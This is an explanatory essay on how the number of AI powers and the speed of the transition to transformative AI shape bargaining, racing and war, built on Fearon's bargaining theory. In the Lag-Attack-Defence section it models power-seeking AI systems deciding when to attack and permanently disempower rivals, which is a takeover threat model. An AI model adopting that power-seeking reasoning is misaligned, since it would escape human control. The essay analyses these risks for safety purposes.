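# How the number of AI powers and the path to transformative AI affect bargaining, cooperation and conflict

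## The question, and why bargains fail

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Nobody knows who would control such systems or how quickly they would arrive. The polarity of the resulting world is the number of actors with comparable top-level power. That world could be unipolar, with one government or company far ahead of everyone else; bipolar, with two rivals roughly level; or multipolar, with more than two holding similar systems. The transition path is how the world gets there from today, including the speed of change, the gaps between rivals, and how much each can see of the others' progress.

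The number of AI powers and the path to transformative AI both affect whether powerful actors strike deals, race, threaten or fight. Scholars of international relations have long argued about which distribution of power is safest, and one branch of their field, the bargaining theory of war, helps break the question into parts. Fighting destroys things the parties could have shared, so before any war there should have been some settlement that would have left both better off. The theory is about what kept them from reaching it.

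### Transformative AI, powers and paths

The definition of transformative AI goes back to Karnofsky's (2016) essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Karnofsky also gave more concrete tests, under which AI systems would qualify if, for instance, they could carry out broad scientific research without human help or do the tasks that made up the majority of full-time jobs in 2016.

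The core definition of transformative AI is based on its effects. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Transformative AI* contrasts it on this point with artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, which are defined by what a system can do. Effects are hard to specify in advance. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compares the definitions then in use, finds it far from obvious what change on the scale of the industrial revolution would mean. Open Philanthropy itself reported that most people who encounter the definition misread it, perhaps because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" sounds so similar. This vagueness does limited harm when studying conflict, because the important question there is whether a technology could shift the balance of power between those who have it and those who do not, and any technology comparable to industrialisation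 would do that.

The number of powers depends on whether we count developers, states or AI systems. Suppose four companies in one country lead the field and no foreign firm comes close. The world is then multipolar among developers but unipolar among states, provided the government can direct the companies or take over their systems when it chooses. Now suppose all the major governments join in one bloc, but the AI systems that run its armies and markets pursue different goals and deal with one another as separate parties. There is then one human faction but several AI factions. Conversely, hostile states could rely on AI systems that cooperate across the border.

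The level at which we count actors matters because it determines who can enforce a deal. A court can enforce a contract between two companies under one government, but no court can compel two states to keep an agreement. Deals between AI systems would depend heavily on whether one system could inspect another and verify how it will behave. Here, "AI-enabled actor" means a state, company or other group whose power rests on advanced AI, or an AI system that acts for itself. The number of actors can also change during the transition. A developer might lead alone for a year and then share the lead with three others, so what matters is how many there are when the parties make lasting decisions.

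Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, distinguish a sudden path to control from a gradual one. In the sudden version, one group builds far more powerful AI systems than anyone else and uses them to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. They compare this to the Spanish conquest in the Americas. In the gradual version, machines take over more and more work until hardly anyone can earn an income from labour, and the relatively few people who own the capital and the AI systems control the future. They compare this to the slow spread of Western values and institutions, which came to dominate large parts of the world because the societies that held them were economically and militarily successful. Either path can end with a small dominant group, so a slow transition does not guarantee a multipolar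 world.

### The bargaining range

The modern form of the theory comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon set aside wars that leaders start irrationally or because others will bear the costs, and used a model with only a few numbers to ask how two rational states could end up fighting.

Two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability 0.6, and the war costs each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A prefers any settlement that gives it more than 0.5. B prefers any settlement that gives it more than 0.3, which leaves A less than 0.7. Every split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore better for both than war, and that interval is the bargaining range. In general, if *p* is A's chance of winning and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are the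 two sides' costs, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, so its width is the sum of the costs.

Fearon gives the example of two players who can either agree on how to split $100 or fight over it, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average ($50 minus the $20 cost), so both do better with any whole-dollar split that gives each at least $31.

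It follows that lopsided power does not by itself cause war, which bears directly on polarity. If A's chance of victory rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the bargaining range moves to between 0.8 and 1.0 but stays the same width. B gets little from the bargain, but more than it would expect from a war it would almost certainly lose. One side's expectation of gain does not explain a war either. If A has a 0.6 chance of victory but holds only 0.3 of the prize today, it would rather fight than leave things as they are. B would still do better to concede about 0.2 more than to fight, because it would keep about 0.5 instead of the 0.3 it could expect from war. A full explanation has to show what stopped B from making the offer or A from accepting it.

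In the model, the costs of war are relative to the stakes. Fearon pointed out that two states with little to win from each other have large relative costs even if a war would do little damage. Conversely, if rivals come to believe that control of transformative AI decides everything else, the cost of war shrinks relative to the prize and the bargaining range narrows, even though the weapons are as destructive as before. Clarke and Whittlestone described ways AI might also lower an attacker's costs directly. For example, it could make the origin of an attack harder to trace, and an attacker might do substantial damage by striking data centres alone. But more powerful weapons could make war costlier for everyone, which would widen the range. The model does not determine which effect is larger.

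Fearon's result rests on three assumptions: there is a true probability of victory, which rational states know exists even if they disagree about what it is; the parties do not enjoy gambling for its own sake; and they can divide the prize finely. He thought all three were mild. He then looked for reasons why the parties might fail to agree even when there is a range of deals that both prefer to fighting. He considered two reasons convincing, private information and commitment problems, and doubted a third, indivisible stakes.

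### Private information

The range exists even if the parties can't see it. Suppose A puts its chance of victory at 0.8 while B puts its own at 0.6. A will accept no less than 0.7 of the prize, and B will let A have at most 0.5, so no split satisfies both. This happens whenever the sum of the two estimates exceeds 1 by more than the combined costs of war. Here the excess is 0.4 and the costs are 0.2.

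Fearon did not accept such a disagreement as a complete explanation, because it leaves open why the two sides don't share their evidence. Each side knows that its estimate rests on partial evidence, and rational parties who pooled their evidence would arrive at the same estimate and so find the bargaining range.

The same puzzle arises when the sides agree about strength but one misjudges how much the other is willing to suffer. Suppose both accept that A would win with probability 0.6 and that war would do A 0.1 of harm. A is unsure how much harm war would do to B, and sees a 60 per cent chance that it is 0.3 and a 40 per cent chance that it is only 0.1. If A demands 0.7, B gives way in either case. If A demands 0.9, B gives way only if its harm from war would be 0.3. Otherwise they fight, which is worth 0.5 to A. Demanding 0.9 therefore brings A 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 on average.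 This is more than 0.7, so A demands 0.9 and runs a 40 per cent risk of a war that the smaller demand would have avoided.

A cannot learn B's costs by asking, because B would claim to have low costs even if they were high, in order to face a smaller demand. Fearon proved for this kind of model that costless announcements change neither the demand nor the risk of war, as long as A does not choose among demands at random. To be believed, B has to do something that a less resolute state would avoid, such as mobilising troops or staking its leaders' reputation at home. Such steps are informative because they are dangerous, and they can cause the war they were meant to prevent.

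Fearon's main example is the crisis of July 1914. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military action against Serbia. The warning was true, but Russia could have said the same thing if it were bluffing, and Germany had already discounted it. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had written to his ambassador in London that St. Petersburg was certain to do "some blustering".

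Russia did not know how strong Japan was before the two went to war in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. If the Russians had known this too, they might have offered more in the negotiations of 1903. Japan could not just tell them, because they would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it meant to win would have spoiled the plan. AI developers and their governments could face a similar problem. To prove how capable a new system is, its owner may have to reveal methods that rivals can copy or weaknesses that they can prepare to exploit. Such misjudgments are less likely if the transition to transformative AI happens in public view, with systems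 that outsiders can test, than if it happens in secret.

It is less certain how often private information about strength causes wars. Rational leaders with hidden information should lower their estimate of victory when an adversary refuses to back down, but Fearon admitted that he knew of no clear case of this. He suggested that the difficulty of thinking through a complicated world might matter more. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that private information explains long wars poorly, since each side usually knows the other well after a few years of fighting, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. He argued that it also fits 1939 badly, because Britain had been unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s and moved towards war as it became more certain of them. Better information would not have produced a deal, because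 Britain was unwilling to satisfy the aims it revealed.

### Commitment problems

Sometimes both sides want a deal, but one cannot convince the other that it will keep its word later. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each prefers peace to a shoot-out, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. An agreement to leave each other alone would benefit both, but neither can trust the other to keep it. Repeated dealings often sustain cooperation, but they do not help here because a gunslinger who is betrayed may not survive to retaliate.

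States are in this position if striking first improves the odds enough. In the running example, A wins with probability 0.6 when both attack at once. Suppose this rises to 0.75 if A strikes first and falls to 0.45 if B does. A will now keep the peace only for a share above 0.65, and B only if A's share stays below 0.55. Both sides still prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to a war in which both attack at once, but under every split at least one side does better by striking first. The self-enforcing range disappears when the gain from going first, here 0.3, exceeds the combined costs of war, here 0.2.

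Clarke and Whittlestone named several ways AI might increase first-strike advantages. It could help to find nuclear launch sites that are now secure, disable an opponent's nuclear command by cyber attack, or create powerful but vulnerable military systems that their owner must use early or lose. Fearon's reading of history suggests some caution about the extreme case, in which one side would always want to attack no matter how the political dispute was settled. Even in 1914, when European leaders strongly believed in the value of striking first, he did not find them reasoning this way. First-strike advantages more plausibly shrink the bargaining range, which makes every other obstacle harder to overcome. Technology that favours the offensive in another sense, by making battles more decisive, can even help to keep the peace, because parties who care most about survival will avoid a war that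 could end in total defeat.

Bargaining can also fail when the prize is itself a source of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns expected him to use the gain to press for more. The Winter War followed, and both sides suffered heavy losses. Advanced chips, data centres and trained models are also sources of strength, so whoever receives them in a settlement bargains from a stronger position the next time. Fearon found that concessions of this kind lead to war only if the parties cannot transfer power in small enough slices. Rival AI powers could transfer computing capacity gradually, but handing over a copy of a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it work, transfers the whole model at once.

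The most prominent commitment problem in writing about AI arises when power is shifting and the side that expects to fall behind attacks while it still can. Powell argued that first strikes and strategically valuable concessions are versions of the same problem as this one, because all three involve a large, rapid change in the distribution of power.

### Indivisible stakes

If only two outcomes are possible, neither may fall inside the bargaining range. In the running example, the range runs from 0.5 to 0.7, but if the prize can't be divided, A gets either 1 or 0. The Franco-Prussian War was set off by a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which looks like such a case.

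Fearon considered this explanation logically sound but rarely the real one. States can usually pay compensation or bring other issues into the deal. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war. Parties can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done over construction contracts.

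Powell drew a stronger conclusion from the lottery. War over an indivisible prize is already a lottery, with added losses from the fighting. If A and B instead draw lots, with a 0.6 chance for A and 0.4 for B, their expected shares are 0.6 and 0.4. Fighting would give them 0.5 and 0.3, so both gain from the draw. The obstacle is that the loser can refuse to hand over the prize and fight anyway. A company that agrees to arbitration to save legal fees faces the same problem if the other party can ignore the ruling and go to court. On this argument, indivisible stakes are a kind of commitment problem, which leaves two causes of failed bargains instead of three. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare (2023) still presents indivisible goods as a separate cause, alongside uncertainty and shifting power.

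The point matters for AI because control of a dominant system can look like the Spanish throne, which only one party can hold. If Powell is right, the nature of the prize seldom rules out a bargain by itself. Rivals could in principle hold shares in it, pay one another off or draw lots for it. The hard part is making sure that the winner pays and the loser accepts the result.

### Clifton's question

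Fearon ended by challenging those who blame war on the structure of the international system, for example on multipolarity. Anyone who claims that a given number of powers causes war must show how that number creates an information or commitment problem that the parties cannot resolve. Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) applied this approach to AI. Clifton wrote it as a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that works on preventing suffering on a very large scale.

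The agenda's subject is cooperation failure, by which Clifton meant potentially catastrophic inefficiency in interactions among AI-enabled actors. He included war, coercion, and social dilemmas that destroy value over long periods. Coercion counts because carrying out a threat harms both the victim and the party that carries it out. In a two-player social dilemma, each player prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, to cooperating alone, and to a coin toss over who exploits whom, yet still has at least one of two motives to defect. Clifton called these motives greed, the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator, and fear, the extra loss from cooperating with a defector. The standard example is an arms race between two states that would both be better off disarmed. Human governments with narrow but powerful AI tools can fail in all these ways, even if the AI systems have no wills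 of their own.

Clifton gave two reasons to expect something new from AI. The losses from a failed bargain may grow enormously with the power of the bargainers. And AI systems may differ from human ones in their ability to make credible commitments, to modify themselves or build successors, and to model one another. These abilities directly affect Fearon's two causes, and could make bargains more or less likely to fail. A system that can prove it will honour a treaty can also prove it will carry out a threat. Clifton warned of commitment races, in which each side hurries to bind itself before the other does, like two drivers on a collision course who both throw out their steering wheels. Transparency could also help or harm. It makes it hard for a state to build a doomsday device in secret, but it gives each side more reason to bind itself, because the other can see that it has done so.

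Clifton initially conjectured that a unipolar outcome looks preferable, because conflict becomes less likely as a single actor becomes more likely to dominate, "at least after that actor has achieved dominance". He added that the analysis was unlikely to be so simple, and referred to the long dispute in international relations over which distributions of power are safest.

The conjecture needs both qualifications. It doesn't cover the period before one power becomes dominant, when rivals have the most reason to race or attack. It also applies better to conflict than to coercion, which Clifton counted as a failure in its own right. In the bargaining model, once A's chance of victory passes 0.9 and war still costs B 0.1, B would rather give up the entire prize than fight, so B ends up with nothing even though there is no war. Clarke and Whittlestone described an extreme case in which a small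 group subjugates everyone else and uses AI surveillance and manipulation to stay in power for a very long time. Such a world could be peaceful and still be among the worst outcomes.

Clifton left three questions open. The first is whether AI capabilities will improve gradually or in rapid jumps, which one might expect to make a unipolar outcome more likely. The second is which distribution of power carries the least overall risk of catastrophic failure. The third is which policies, if we knew the answer to the second, could concentrate or spread AI capabilities without severe side effects, such as feeding an arms race. Evidence on these questions is scattered across formal models, policy proposals, history and recent events. The cases that follow vary in both the number of powers and the speed of change.

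| Case | Number of powers | Speed of transition |
|---|---|---|
| One developer pulls far ahead | One | Sudden |
| The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949 | One, then two | Sudden, followed by a rival's catch-up |
| Attacking or sabotaging a rival before it pulls ahead | Two or more, with one rising | Fast enough to alarm the others |
| Restraint and shared ownership | Two or more, acting by agreement | Slowed or managed on purpose |
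| Near-equal developers in a race | Two or more | Gradual, with small leads |
| More than two powers | Three or more | Gradual or sudden |
| AI systems as negotiators | Two or more AI systems | Any |
| The United States, China and the laboratories in 2026 | Two leading states, several developers | Fast and still under way |

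## One developer pulls far ahead

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-maker at the top and no rival able to challenge it. The decision-maker could be a government, a company or an AI system. Bostrom thought that one AI project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as an advantage "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", and then use it to create a singleton.

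This is a demanding standard. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the standard also changes over time, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A government that could devastate every rival but would suffer nuclear retaliation does not have a decisive strategic advantage, because domination takes more than the power to destroy. A project with such an advantage may never use it, because its leaders are too cautious or too ethical to try.

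### Does it take a sudden jump?

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Sotala (2016) described the usual view that in a hard takeoff, an AI system becomes superhuman so quickly that people lose control of it and it gains a decisive strategic advantage almost at once. Sotala argued that a system could also gain this advantage without a hard takeoff.

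A gradual takeoff can still be fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. The researcher Tom Davidson, whose forecast it discusses, estimated that about three years would pass between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from history that one developer could gain a decisive advantage even if AI takeoff is gradual. For most of the past, a thirty-year technological lead was probably too short for one power to dominate the rest. During and after the Industrial Revolution it was probably long enough, because much more changed in thirty years. If a gradual AI takeoff resembles the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, the necessary lead shrinks to between four months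 and three years. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology today.

Kokotajlo later withdrew a central step of this argument in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, explaining that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a developer holds ideas that its rivals would need three years to find at today's pace. If everyone starts to innovate ten times faster, the rivals will need less than four months to find them. To stay three years ahead, the leader would have to hold ten times as many unshared ideas.

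He compared the developers to two identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows but the gap stays at three seconds. This represents developers that each rely on their own discoveries. If the leader makes only 10 per cent of its new discoveries itself and takes 90 per cent from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows a little, but the gap in seconds becomes much smaller.

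Kokotajlo still thought a gradual takeoff could produce a decisive advantage, but he considered this less likely the more widely research was spread. He guessed that a corporation would probably gain such an advantage if it did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano found a decisive lead plausible for a major nation but not for a company. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones, so a company might take over a government from within instead of fighting it.

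### From a lead in time to a lead in power

A lead of a few months matters more when progress is faster. If capability doubles every *d* months and one developer is *L* months ahead, the leader's capability is 2<sup>*L*/*d*</sup> times the follower's. A four-month lead is a factor of 2 if capability doubles every four months, 16 if it doubles every month, and 256 if it doubles every half month. In each case, the follower improves at the same rate as the leader and stays four months behind.

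Bostrom gave an example in which the acceleration comes late. A project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover point, after which the system drives most of its own improvement, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A second project starts six months after the first. When the first reaches strong superintelligence in month twelve, the second is still three months short of the crossover point.

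It is less clear what a factor of 256 measures. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that researchers have no agreed measure of intelligence, and that recent growth models often use computational efficiency instead, meaning how much AI labour a given amount of computing power provides. A leader with 256 times as much AI research labour may have no more factories or missiles than its rival. To dominate, the leader must turn its research into military or economic power before the rival catches up or finds a defence.

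### The Lag-Attack-Defence model

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modelled this contest as a question of timing. In a draft on what they call the polarity problem, they ask how likely a single AI system is to end up in charge, given that at least one system exists that plans strategically and seeks power. An attack, in their model, permanently disempowers any rival that has not yet completed a defence. The model has four durations:

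- Takeoff time is how long a system needs, from the moment it comes into existence, before it is acting freely and can plan an attack or a defence.
- Lag time is how long after the first system's takeoff the second system's takeoff begins.
- Attack time is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and complete a defence.

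The leader can attack once its takeoff time and attack time have passed. The follower is safe after the lag time, its own takeoff time and its defence time. Takeoff time appears in both sums and cancels out, so one power results if attack time is shorter than lag time plus defence time. This favours the leader, because a follower that can defend itself as fast as the leader can attack still loses by the length of the lag.

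Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that takeoff time has no effect on polarity. This depends first on their assumption that both systems take equally long to take off. If the leader needs twelve months and a follower that copies its methods needs nine, a four-month lag at the start shrinks to one month by the end. The conclusion also depends on treating success as all or nothing. In their model, an attack works against any unfinished defence and fails against any finished one, no matter how much stronger one side is. The wiki page *Soft-hard takeoff* attributes a different view to Christiano, in which runners-up have AI almost as capable as the leader's and can fight back somewhat effectively. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if relative strength matters in this way, the shape of the takeoff matters too, as in Bostrom's example.

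Nobody knows the durations, so they show how to work with probabilities. If defence takes longer than attack, the leader wins whatever the lag. If the lag is longer than the attack time, the leader strikes before the follower has finished its takeoff. They imagine someone who expects the lag to last months and both attack and defence to take days, and who assigns these probabilities:

| Durations, longest first | Probability | Result |
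|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | One power |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | One power |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | One power |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | One power |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |

The first four rows add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound, because one power can also result when attack takes longest. For example, if the lag is 60 days, defence takes 50 and attack takes 100, attack takes longest but is still shorter than the lag and defence time combined, which is 110 days. The belief that the lag is longer than the attack time accounts for 0.91 of the 0.92.

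Different guesses reverse the result. In another of their examples, all three times are normally distributed: the lag has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 3, attack time a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 3, and defence time a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Lag plus defence minus attack has a mean of 15 + 3 − 30 = −12. If the three are independent, its standard deviation is √(9 + 1 + 9), or about 4.36. A single power emerges only if this quantity is above zero, which is 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the probability of one power is about 0.003. If the average lag were 27, the probability would be one half.

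Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest limiting the resources available to AI systems, which would slow both attack and defence but leave the lag unchanged. If attack takes 100, defence 50 and the lag is 51, the leader wins because lag and defence add up to 101. If scarcity makes attack and defence each take 50 per cent longer, attack takes 150 while lag and defence add up to 126, so the follower is safe. The original numbers are so close that a slowdown of just over 2 per cent would have been enough.

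This remedy of slowing attack and defence by the same proportion can save the follower only if attack takes longer than defence. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that defence probably takes longer, at least in cyber conflict with modest resources. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random. The chance that they find the same one is only 1 per cent. Defence may gain the advantage, though, if the defender can invest enough to find nearly all the flaws.

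The same calculation suggests that takeoff speed could still matter. If faster progress produces systems that plan attacks and defences in hours instead of weeks, but the lag between developers is still months, the lag determines the outcome. The more useful remedies may therefore be those that shorten the lag or give the follower a head start on defence, for example by having engineers find and patch flaws before anyone releases the system.

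### Choosing whether to attack

In the basic model, the leader attacks automatically. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also give a version in which the leader weighs the values of a successful attack (*V*), a failed attack (*F*) and not attacking (*N*). If it puts its chance of success at *p*, it attacks when *pV* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *N*, that is, when *p* > (*N* − *F*)/(*V* − *F*).

Suppose victory is worth 1, leaving the rival alone is worth 0.3, and a failed attack is worth 0. The leader attacks if it thinks its chance of success is above 0.3. If failure would bring retaliation and is worth −1, the threshold rises to 0.65. A leader that puts its chances at 0.92 attacks in both cases. Even when it expects retaliation, it holds back only if it values sharing power nearly as much as victory. If leaving the rival alone is worth 0.9, for example, the threshold with retaliation is 0.95.

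For the follower, being attacked with an unfinished defence is about as bad as being attacked with none, so it starts building one if there is any real chance of finishing in time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that leaders will almost always attack and followers will almost always defend, unless a failed attack carries a heavy penalty. They suggest raising that penalty, for instance through trade that a failed attacker would lose, and designing AI systems to care less about the distant future, so that they gain less from sole control.

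Letting either side attack or defend changes little. If the leader defends, the follower's attack succeeds only if the follower's lag plus the time its attack takes is shorter than the time the leader needs to set up its defence, and the leader may attack first. Whether each system knows if it is ahead matters more. A system that might be the follower is less confident that its attack would succeed and has more reason to fear being attacked, so it leans towards defence.

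Additional rivals have a similar effect, because a leader that wants sole control must beat all of them. If its chance against each is 0.92 and the contests are independent, it has about a 0.72 chance of beating four rivals (0.92<sup>4</sup>) and about a 0.43 chance of beating ten. It must also divide its resources among the attacks. But the contests may not be independent. If all the rivals run similar software, the leader could defeat them all by exploiting one flaw, which is why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein want AI systems to differ from one another.

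### If the two sides can make a deal

All these versions assume that bargaining cannot avert the attack. This assumption matters most for whether there is war or peace, and it leads to advice that conflicts with the bargaining theory of war. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend keeping AI systems uncertain about their rivals' capabilities, although Fearon saw such uncertainty as a cause of war. They explain that better information helps to prevent conflict only between parties that can make deals and keep them.

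Suppose a deal is possible, the leader has a 0.92 chance of winning a prize worth 1, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. Both sides then do better with any split that gives the leader more than 0.82, so the leader has no need to attack. The follower survives but keeps less than 0.18. If the leader were certain to win and an attack would cost it only 0.01, the follower could keep at most 0.01. When the two sides can bargain, the race between attack and defence therefore determines the terms of the settlement, not whether there is a war. Two powers remain, but the follower may have little real independence.

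Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that such deals would last. They think both of Fearon's obstacles apply, since AI systems would have private information about their strength and reasons to break their promises. A follower that makes concessions can't be sure the leader won't attack anyway. They argue that if the leader's chance of winning grows over time, concessions only strengthen its incentive to attack later.

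A growing lead seems less dangerous than one that is about to disappear. A leader whose advantage is growing can demand more each year without fighting, and has little reason to hurry. In the paper's basic model, the leader's advantage is about to disappear, because an attack is certain to succeed until the follower completes its defence and certain to fail afterwards. To avoid an attack, the follower would have to promise to leave the defence unfinished, or to honour the old terms once it was safe. If nothing can hold the follower to that promise, the leader has good reason to attack while it can.

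They allow that large gains from trade could give the leader a reason to keep an agreement. They also make an exception for AI systems designed to tell the truth and keep their bargains, but say that such systems would not be maximising expected utility. That claim seems too strong, because a system can value honesty highly and still choose whatever it expects to be best by its own values. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, like Clifton, suggest that advanced AI could help the parties make binding commitments. If it could do this early enough, the leader and the follower might avoid the attack even if the follower is far behind.

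### Would several powers be safer for humanity?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think humans would fare better if many AI systems survived than if one defeated all the others. Suppose each new system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. If one system defeats the rest, there is a 10 per cent chance that the winner shares human values. If a large number survive, about 10 per cent of them will. Those systems could speak up for humans, and humans might have some influence as members of a coalition, as small states sometimes do.

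The argument relies on the systems' values being independent. If each of ten independent systems has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65 per cent. But developers may train their systems in similar ways and make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten systems share human values and a 90 per cent chance that none does, so having more systems gives no protection. Greater variety among the systems would make their values more independent, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that it could also make a single method of aligning them all harder to find.

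A minority of friendly systems may not be able to protect anyone, either. If one system in ten is friendly and the other nine have other goals, the nine might find it easier to agree with each other than with the friendly one. If the precautions that keep a system aligned also slow it down, friendly systems are more likely to fall behind and lose.

The safety argument is also in tension with the model, because it depends on AI systems forming coalitions and rarely fighting, whereas the model assumes they can't bargain their way out of conflict. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that long wars between AI systems could kill humans as bystanders. In the model this danger disappears after the first round, because the model assumes that a completed defence works forever. Without that assumption, systems that can't bargain might keep fighting, and the case for several powers would be much weaker.

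They also concede that encouraging more AI projects, which would shorten the lags, makes it harder for humanity to refrain from building power-seeking systems or to catch dangerous ones in time. Clifton's conjecture that one power would be safer because there would be less conflict does not directly contradict them, since he was considering losses from conflict and they were mainly considering who controls the winner. If people could reliably control their AI systems, the danger of a singleton would depend on who controlled it.

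### Can a lead run away?

The most direct argument for a runaway lead is that AI will automate AI research. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues call this view the dominance doctrine in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*. Its supporters expect that once AI systems do most of the research, progress will depend on the systems themselves, and the first developer to reach that point will turn even a small lead into one that nobody can overcome. Supporters of what the paper calls the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over many human tasks without letting one actor prevail over all the others.

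Researchers have been divided over the claim that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. In a 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), the median respondent put the chance that this claim was broadly correct at between 41 and 60 per cent.

Exponential growth alone does not produce a runaway lead. If two developers both double their capability every four months, a leader with twice the follower's capability keeps that ratio, although the absolute gap widens. The ratio grows only if the leader improves faster than the follower at any given level of capability, or if both grow faster than exponentially.

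Whether automated research would grow that fast depends on two opposing effects. In the economic models Ord reviews, better AI provides more research labour, but extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work and new ideas become harder to find. If computing power is fixed, growth is faster than exponential only when the benefit of extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In the standard equations, capability then reaches infinity at a definite date. The infinity is not meant literally, but it suggests an extremely sharp acceleration.

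Ord argues that this kind of growth is harder to achieve than the equations suggest, because improvement comes in rounds. A developer has to design, train and test one system before that system can help build the next. If the length of a round, which Ord calls the generation time, can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, so capability stays finite however much each round adds. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Even if they could, they would also have to shrink fast enough. An endless series of rounds lasting a half, a quarter, an eighth of a year and so on would fit into one year, but a series lasting one year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on would not fit into any finite period.

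A runaway lead is still possible under this result, because growth faster than exponential widens the ratio between a leader and a rival a fixed time behind, even if capability never reaches infinity. Suppose every round takes equally long and adds the square of current capability. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. The leader is at first 2 times as capable as a rival one round behind, then 3, 7 and 43 times. Ord himself warns that automated research would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, and make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

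In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) expects several AI powers instead of one. He argues that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, that physical constraints limit how fast hardware can grow, and that the gaps between competitors are narrow. Diminishing returns would matter most if they kept growth at or below an exponential rate, because then the ratio between the leader's capabilities and its rivals' would not keep growing, even with a long lead.

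How far one developer can pull ahead also depends on the kind of feedback loop. Rendall and colleagues cite *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought, on loops that could improve AI software, AI chip quality and the capacity to produce chips at scale. One company could run the software loop in its own data centres. The production loop needs factories, machines and materials from several countries, so it would probably be slower, more visible and harder for one developer to keep to itself.

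Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers how a country could become dominant without attacking anyone. If AI makes bigger economies grow faster, a lead in size increases on its own. Forethought uses the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub>/(1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*), where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is an economy's starting size and *k* sets the pace. If one economy starts at size 2 and another at size 1, with *k* at 0.01, the first is 6 times as large as the second after 40 years and 51 times as large after 49.

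Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output, and if the countries that produce the other 75 per cent traded freely with each other, they would grow faster than the United States could. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else alone. Forethought thinks AI could raise the United States' share above half. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar gain would give the United States about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

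No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive at first. But even if every country's output fell to a third of its previous level, a country that had produced more than half of the world's output would still produce more than half. It could use that position to demand a trade deal that kept it ahead, and so dominate through bargaining without a war.

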